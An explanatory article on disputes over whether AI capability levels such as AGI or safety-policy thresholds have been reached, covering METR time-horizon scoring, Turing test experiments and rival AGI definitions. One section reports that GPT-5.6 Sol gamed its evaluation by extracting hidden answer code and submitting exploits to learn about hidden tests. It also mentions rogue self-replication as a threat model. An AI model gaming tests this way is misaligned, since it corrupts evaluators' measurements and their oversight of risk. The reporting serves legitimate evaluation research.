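# Disputes over whether an AI capability level has been reached

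## What is a capability level, and why is it hard to say when one is reached?

A capability level is a named degree of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, and people treat it as something a system either has or hasn't reached. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Others, such as "High" and "Critical", appear in AI companies' safety policies. People who have watched the same system do the same things often disagree about whether it has reached a given level, and contracts, bets and safety promises now depend on the answer.

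Some capability levels are part of a scale. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. The grades are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The paper classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, which means a system at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

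A milestone is a capability level that people use to mark progress. One example is the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, under which AGI has arrived when a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee.

A threshold is a capability level at which a rule, contract or safety policy requires someone to act. OpenAI has several in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. By November 2026 OpenAI had ruled that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach High in self-improvement. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage with this ruling in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

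A threshold usually comes with a commitment to act in a stated way if a model reaches it. OpenAI has committed to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing High models, and it added safeguards to the GPT-5.6 models because of this commitment.

The threshold exists because of a threat model, which is an account of how AI could cause serious harm and what capabilities this would take. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used two threat models when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One was the automation of AI research, in which AI takes over the work of making better AI, and the other was rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps itself running outside human control. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step on both counts.

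The same level can serve several of these purposes. AGI is a grade on DeepMind's scale and a milestone in forecasts, and it has been a threshold in a contract.

### Four things to disagree about

Two people can watch the same AI system work for a day and disagree about whether it has reached a capability level. They may define the level differently, score the work differently, or dispute who has the authority to decide. One of them may also suspect that the test didn't show everything the model can do. Identifying the source of the disagreement helps because evidence that would settle one kind is often useless for another.

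Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that people who seem to share a definition of AGI disagree on the details, such as whether the system must match people or beat them, whether it must do so at all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether "cognitive tasks" means most of them or every one. Some definitions are based on economically valuable work and others on how efficiently a system learns something new. Two people could agree on every prediction about what AI will do over the next five years and still give different dates for AGI because they mean different things by the term, and no test result would settle their disagreement.

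The problem remains even with a carefully graded scale. The 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* noted that the DeepMind paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general rather than narrow, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Evaluators have to make these choices before they can apply the grades.

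### One model at 11, 71 and 270 hours

Scoring causes problems even when everyone accepts the definition and the test. The clearest example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

METR usually measures AI capability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) clarifies that this does not measure how long the AI can keep running.

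The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time relevant experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. For a task that takes a person time t, the agent's estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here h is the agent's horizon, the human time at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

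With GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was deciding which results to use when fitting the curve. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. Sol did this more than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness (the software that controls what a model sees and can use during a test). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

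METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of those attempts. The last column of the table compares the results with an illustrative 24-hour threshold, which doesn't come from any actual policy.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Has it reached 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
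| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated | Yes |

So the same model, on the same tasks, either falls short of the bar or exceeds it more than tenfold. The one estimate below the bar is also weak evidence, because its interval extends to 40 hours. The interval around the 71-hour estimate begins at 13. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result with a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which would be a reason to doubt the scale.

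There were independent reasons to doubt it. In March, METR (2026) had counted only about 230 tasks in the suite, none longer than 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours come from extending the curve beyond the length of any task. Leaving out the cheating attempts made this worse because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Which of the three treatments is correct depends on what the measurement is for. If the aim is to learn whether the model can do a day and a half of engineering without cheating, a stolen answer is a failure, and METR's standard method looks right. For someone worried about an AI evading its controls, the theft is informative, but as evidence of a different skill from the one the task was meant to test. It is hard to see a use for which 270 hours would be the right number, but the case against it still depends on the measurement's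 purpose, which a threshold defined only as "a time horizon of 24 hours" leaves out.

The curve is also a scoring choice, though its effect is smaller. METR estimated in March that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, enough to move a model from 30 hours to under 20 and across the illustrative bar. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

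These problems are growing. METR (2026) reported in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were widening as it ran out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in another METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

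METR still reached a verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and it based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in capabilities. A bad measurement matters most when a model is close to the threshold, and METR thought Sol was well below it.

### What the test missed, and who decides

A model that cheats on a task might still be able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat. Scores therefore depend partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Prompts, tools and further training can all change a score, so a low score may reflect either a weak model or poor elicitation.

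A similar dispute arises over AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd discusses the common claim that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the scaffolding yet, nobody has AGI yet. The reply is fair if AGI means a working system. But someone who uses the word for the underlying model can accept every fact Todd cites and still make the claim, so the dispute is partly about meaning.

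The remaining source of difficulty is authority. In the Sol evaluation, METR could give an opinion, but OpenAI decided whether the threshold had been reached. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

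In a dispute from November 2026, questions of meaning, measurement and authority were hard to separate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions, but said it was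 hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

The dispute involves both what "dramatic" means, and so whether a doubling qualifies, and whether the true figure is 2 or 1.3. Outsiders can do little to settle the second question, which is about measurement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a reader convinced by Cotra on both points would have only her interpretation of Anthropic's policy.

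### Borderline cases

Some disagreement would remain even if we could measure an AI system's capabilities perfectly, because terms like "AGI" are vague. A word is vague when, between its clear cases and clear non-cases, there are borderline cases that no further fact would settle. For example, one can count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but even a complete list of the work a system can do would not settle whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

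Vague definitions and rival definitions are separate problems, but the unevenness of current AI makes both worse. Todd describes today's systems as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. METR's January post reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Toner observes that if abilities had risen together, a system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Because they have not, a system can meet some definitions for a long period while plainly failing others.

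Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. From far away, everyone in the car knows where they are going, but on arrival they can disagree about whether they are there. Suppose the drive starts in Chicago. The driver doesn't need an official boundary of the Bay Area to head west, and in Nebraska nobody disputes that it lies ahead. The disagreement starts somewhere on the outskirts, where one passenger says they have arrived and another is waiting to see San Francisco.

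People can disagree about where San Francisco's outskirts end and still agree that downtown is in San Francisco and Chicago is not. Similarly, AGI excludes a spam filter and would include a system that outdid every human expert at every cognitive task. The concept has content because it sorts these cases, and people used it for years to say where research was heading. Borderline cases alone don't show that it is empty, since baldness, adulthood and most places have them too.

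Toner uses almost the same image, a "fuzzy cloud" that looks like a point from a distance, but draws a harsher conclusion. She accepts that a word can be fuzzy, but argues that today's systems are now inside the cloud, so the word makes different listeners think of different things. She would rather people named the specific development they had in mind, such as fully automated AI research. This is compatible with Irving's comparison, since "the Bay Area" is precise enough to describe where someone is driving but too vague to deliver a parcel to.

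AI Snake Oil poses a sharper challenge by asking why AGI's arrival would not be obvious if it is such a momentous milestone. This is a good argument against expecting everything to change on a single day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. But a change without a clear date can still be large. Historians still argue over when industrialisation began, though it transformed the countries it reached.

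When a rule needs a date, people can pick a point in the borderline region, as the law does when it makes adulthood begin at eighteen. The exact age is partly arbitrary, though four or sixty would be a mistake. The line works because the law sets it in advance. If a passenger agrees in Chicago that reaching San Jose will count as arriving, then insists in San Jose on going to the Golden Gate Bridge, the passenger can no longer justify this by saying that the destination was vague.

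## Do people redefine intelligence whenever machines catch up?

AI researchers have long complained that when a machine does something people had said would take intelligence, critics decide that it didn't take intelligence after all. Researchers call this the AI effect. It is a form of moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after seeing the result.

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, quotes the passage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, credits Larry Tesler with a shorter version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people regard a system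 as "just computation" once they understand how it works.

Alan Turing had made Brooks's point in a 1948 report. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him as saying that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people could disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had found out the rules it follows.

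None of these remarks included a count of how often people redefine intelligence this way, and most came from people who build AI and would like more credit for it. Only chess and the Turing test are documented well enough to check the claim.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Critics rejected chess as a test of machine intelligence before computers could play it well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was at first happy to use the game as a test, but in the second half of 1949 two of his critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, dismissed it as unimpressive because it is bound by rules. They wanted to see a machine master language.

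Others still thought chess was deep enough to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. Programs that good, he wrote, would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry. Davis, who quotes the forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

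In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game. Kasparov won the match, but the lost game shook him. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), he called one of the machine's pawn moves his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson from the same game. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

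In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won its rematch against Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that a year earlier he had told his AI students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He also noticed how many people were now "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent. A commentary in the Washington Examiner gave the usual reason, that computers do not think and "simply calculate", in this case 200 million positions a second. Kasparov thought the machine had beaten him more through its judgement of positions than through its speed.

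Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was reasonable, even though it looks like a textbook case of the AI effect. He had claimed that beating everyone at chess takes general intelligence. Deep Blue could beat the best player alive but had no general intelligence, since it could only play chess. This contradicted his claim, so he was right to drop it. His forecast was still wrong, which gave anyone who remembered it reason to be warier the next time an expert said a task requires general intelligence.

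### Turing's test and the machines that passed it

By 1950 Turing had accepted his critics' demand that a thinking machine be able to use language. He set aside the question "can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

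The best attempt to run this game with modern systems is the experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI for up to five minutes, then judged which one was the human. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

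All the language models received a basic prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Two of them, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, also ran with a "persona" prompt, which added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment also included ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which produces canned replies to keywords. A later replication gave interrogators 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

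The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
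| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

If interrogators can't tell the machine from the human, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. Careless guessing would also produce 50%, but interrogators reliably spotted ELIZA, so they were paying attention. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human significantly more often than the real people it competed with. Giving interrogators an extra ten minutes didn't help them identify it reliably.

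Much of the reaction criticized the Turing test itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, called it "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* describes a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 where speakers agreed to retire the test because people are so easy to fool. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, said that fluent language, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence".

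Jones and Bergen also have doubts, based on the transcripts. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but 61% of games in the experiment included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something, they tended to be right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Interrogators had changed their idea of what gives a machine away, though the rules of Turing's game were the same.

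### Why the criteria change

One explanation is that people want to stay special. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this, and *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

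The researchers had also expected participants who had read about AI to downgrade attributes that machines share, such as logic and language, but the participants didn't. So the experiment found that people promote attributes machines lack, but it didn't find the downgrading that AI researchers complain about. It also asked about being human, and a person can think that love is essential to humanity without thinking that it is a sign of intelligence. Santoro and Monin add that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

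Research on art comes closer to showing a double standard. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. The drop was larger among people who believe that only humans are creative. Differences in quality can't explain this, because the artwork was the same. But if creativity depends partly on how something was made, the label is relevant information, so some of the drop may be fair.

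Other studies give mixed evidence. Esade's *The invisible shift* found that students who read about AI taking jobs put more stress on creativity in their résumés, but that would be a sensible way to look for work even if their view of intelligence hadn't changed. *AI-induced dehumanization* found a shift in the other direction: people who dealt with machines that seemed socially and emotionally capable came to see other people as less human. None of these experiments tested the AI effect directly by asking people to write down a criterion for intelligence and then showing them a machine that met it.

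A more mundane explanation is that people stop noticing technology once it is routine. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI and are now phone features. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) suggests that calculators pushed arithmetic out of what people count as intelligence and made it rarer in intelligence tests, and that the same may be happening to spelling and encyclopedic knowledge. Few people would now call a colleague brilliant for doing long division, so the new standard applies to humans too and doesn't reflect prejudice against machines.

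The remaining explanation is that people learned that a machine can have a skill without having general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that the usual description of the AI effect confuses the process of intelligence with its product. A person must use general ability to learn to play strong chess, so the skill is good evidence of the ability. Deep Blue could play because its programmers had used their own general ability to build it. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a program of about 960 lines had beaten the average human score on some IQ tests. IQ tests work on people because someone who is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others, but this program could do only a few kinds of puzzle.

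### Telling revision from evasion

Someone who changes their definition of intelligence after a machine catches up can be vain, used to the technology and still correct, so guessing at motives won't settle much. The reasons they give for the change are more useful. A test like chess stands in for a quality that people care about but can't observe directly. When a machine passes, people can conclude either that it has that quality or that the test was a poor stand-in. The result is compatible with both conclusions, so people need other reasons to choose between them.

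**Did the critic state the doubt before the result?** A critic who objected early can't have chosen the objection to escape the conclusion. Jefferson and Polanyi stated their doubts about chess nearly half a century before the result. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wrote in 1995 that passing the Turing test was not a sensible goal for AI, and Marcus made his complaint about gullibility in 2014. Mitchell's wider worry also came early. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) warned that machines can use statistical shortcuts to do well on a benchmark without having the skill it is named after. Hofstadter fails this criterion on chess, because his view before the result was the opposite of his later one. His later doubt was still correct, because a result can show that a test was bad. But a critic who objects late should be able to say what they learned from the result, as Hofstadter could.

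**Does the new test follow from the original purpose?** The computer scientist Kenneth Regan writes that computer chess began as a way to gain insight into the human mind and then became a quest for computing power. Someone who wanted that insight could fairly be unimpressed by Deep Blue. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) excerpts a profile in which Hofstadter was still asking "what is thinking?"

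In 2014, Marcus proposed replacing the Turing test with a "comprehension challenge", in which a machine has to follow something like a television episode and answer questions about it. This fits the Turing test's purpose well, since conversation was supposed to reveal understanding. But by his own account nobody had fully built the new test, and he guessed that building it would cost $25 million to $50 million. Until a replacement test is built, its author can keep withholding a pass whatever machines do.

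**Would the critic have reasoned the same way about a failure?** There is a bit of arithmetic behind this question. Before the test, a critic's probability that the machine is intelligent has to equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each is:

P(intelligent) = P(pass) × P(intelligent given pass) + P(fail) × P(intelligent given fail)

If a failure would lower the critic's estimate, a pass must raise it. Suppose she starts at 20% and thinks a pass and a failure are equally likely. If a failure would lower her estimate to 10%, a pass must raise it to 30%. She may raise it by less if the machine passed in some shallow way, but then she must raise it by more for a better kind of pass.

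"They simply calculate" is a weak objection here because it applies to every program, so for anyone who believed it, the match was never a test of thought. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, argued at the Royal Society meeting that language models show the test to be irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". Her argument has the same weakness, since that description would also have explained why the models failed if they had.

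Marcus is more consistent, since he dismissed an earlier chatbot's victory on the same grounds. But he also cites a failure as evidence, writing that ChatGPT without the persona prompt lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o did lose overall, by 21% to 23%, but that gap is too small to mean much, and GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the prompt. The comparison is fair evidence that the pass depended on prompting, but losing to ELIZA can't be evidence about a machine's intelligence if passing isn't.

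So there are good reasons to give chess less weight as evidence of intelligence, and not to treat the Turing test as proof of it, but the results were still informative. Gonçalves asks who, before machines mastered language, would have said that using it takes no intelligence. Critics who objected early can point to those objections. But someone who spent years citing chatbots' failures as proof that machines can't think should have changed their mind at least a little when chatbots improved.

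### Lowering the bar

People can also weaken a standard to declare success. A similar psychological error is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see more understanding in a program's output than is there. Weizenbaum was shocked that some people believed his simple chatbot, ELIZA, understood them and asked to be alone with it. Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, and shows that Turing knew of both in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with "something alive".

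Interrogators in the Jones and Bergen experiment took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, but many did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so its score is a less clear example than it looks.

The clearest case of a lowered bar is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers announced in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of its judges. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for bad English and ignorance, and it changed the subject when it couldn't answer. The 30% pass mark came from Turing's prediction of how well machines would do by 2000, which he didn't propose as a standard for passing. Judges who are right 70% of the time can still usually tell the machine from a person.

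The studies leading up to the 2025 experiment contained a subtler mistake. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a two-party test, in which an interrogator talks to one witness and judges whether it is human. GPT-4 was judged human 49.7% of the time, against 66% for real people, and the paper reported that it fell short. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the same format and reported 54% against 67%. It called this a pass, although the gap had shrunk only from 16 points to 13. In a two-party test, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 67%, so 50% was too low a pass mark. The three-party design fixed this because the interrogator always chooses between a person and a machine, so a score of 50% means that the interrogator can't tell them apart.

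It is harder to say whether the persona prompt lowered the bar again. Gonçalves reads Turing as wanting humanlike mistakes to come from learning, "without special 'coaching'", and as excluding machines engineered just to pass. A prompt to act young, shy and slangy looks a lot like coaching. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a model with none would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can imitate people, but it gives less support to the idea that they understand what makes someone seem human. Bergen more or less concedes this, telling UC San Diego that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take".

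## What do the main definitions of AGI measure?

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. Gubrud's wording doesn't specify how to check whether a particular system qualifies. That requires an operational definition, which names the observations or test results that decide whether the term applies.

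The four main kinds of operational definition now in use each measure something different: paid work, performance against skilled adults, a range of mental abilities, or efficiency at learning. They also differ in whom they compare the machine with, how they combine the results, and how high they set the threshold, so a system can qualify as AGI under one definition but not another.

### Outperforming people at paid work

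OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures performance at work that people pay for. "Humans" presumably means people who do the work for a living, since outperforming a random adult at dentistry would have little economic value. The systems must outperform humans at "most" of this work, but the charter has no scoring rule.

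Anyone who applies the definition has to write their own rule for listing the kinds of work in the economy, judging whether the AI does each one better than people, and adding up the results. Even when the judgments are the same, the answer can depend on whether the rule counts jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000. An AI that outperforms all of the first group and none of the second outperforms 60% of workers, but they earn only 31% of the wages.

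The best-known attempt to measure part of this is OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks are modelled on work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, the paper reported that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality" and that scores had been rising roughly linearly.

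This is good evidence about finished pieces of work, but the charter covers more. A model might write better briefs than an experienced lawyer and still be unable to keep a case moving for six months while the client changes her mind. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" presumably covers keeping the case moving, whereas the paper's analysis of cost and speed includes human oversight of the models. Comparing models with experts also makes the result harder to interpret. A model that falls slightly short of people with 14 years' experience may already beat the typical worker, and the charter doesn't specify which group to compare it with.

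The latest verdicts are from 2026. Todd says that AI has clearly not met the charter's definition, which he takes to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. "Almost any" is stricter than the charter's "most", so his reading makes it easier to conclude that AI falls short. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, says we can't determine whether the economic definition has been met until there is evidence of AI substituting for labour. Todd is probably right that it hasn't been met. If AI outperformed people at most paid work, employers would have an enormous incentive to replace them with it, and this would be hard to miss. But firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works, so the absence of mass replacement is weaker evidence about AI's capabilities than about its current use.

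Small changes in wording also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level". A system that exactly matched people at all work would meet this definition but not OpenAI's, which requires systems to "outperform" humans. The report also cites a large survey of AI researchers that asked about two similar-sounding events. The median date was 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

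OpenAI has not made its wording more precise. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but did not define AGI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarized the document as "Less AGI, more power question".

A common objection to economic definitions of AGI is that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. This is a good argument against treating profit as a sign of AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once did. It doesn't work against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because an iPhone doesn't do that.

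### Percentiles of skilled adults

The DeepMind scale by Morris and colleagues classifies AI systems by depth, or how well they perform, and breadth, or how wide a range of tasks they can do. The depth grades run from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the numerical thresholds for the higher ones. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is classified as a narrow Virtuoso.

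"Competent AGI" serves as the threshold because it is the grade closest to what most people had meant by AGI. To reach it, a system has to match the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how sure to be of an answer.

Suppose an evaluator picks ten tasks, and a system scores at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 80th, 65th, 55th, 20th and 5th percentiles of skilled adults. It reaches the Competent threshold (50th percentile) on eight tasks and the Expert threshold (90th percentile) on five. If "most" tasks means more than half, the system is a Competent AGI, one task short of Expert, but if it means nine out of ten, the system isn't even Competent. The paper doesn't define "most" and, as critics noted early on, it doesn't specify the tasks either.

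The comparison with skilled adults is easier to defend. Todd points out that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. A program that translates Finnish better than 99% of adults may only be beating people who speak no Finnish. But a commenter on Todd's essay objected that even a program's percentile among skilled adults depends on which tools those adults are allowed to use, since a mathematician is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and more capable still with mathematical software.

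According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This would help with current AI because, with only two columns, a system that can do 60% of tasks well and one that can do 95% might both be classed as "general", although most arguments about AGI are about the tasks in between.

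According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still placed the best systems at Emerging, below Competent. Todd agreed in 2026, listing tasks at which AI was worse than almost all humans, including projects that take more than a couple of days, piloting a drone, and running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it. The newest model he mentions is GPT-5.4, so his list is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do.

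### A battery of mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, who has criticized the Turing test.

They turn this into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the map by giving many people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, which suggests that those scores depend on a common ability, such as short-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relates the AGI test battery to a list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities on that list, such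 as smell, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

The result is ten domains worth 10% each. Within a domain, narrower skills share the points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1% each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback. A grader tries the system on tasks of each kind and awards the points. The total is

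total = 0.1 × s₁ + 0.1 × s₂ + … + 0.1 × s₁₀

where each s is the percentage of a domain that the system has mastered. AGI is a total of 100%. The table gives the published results as percentage points out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
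| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

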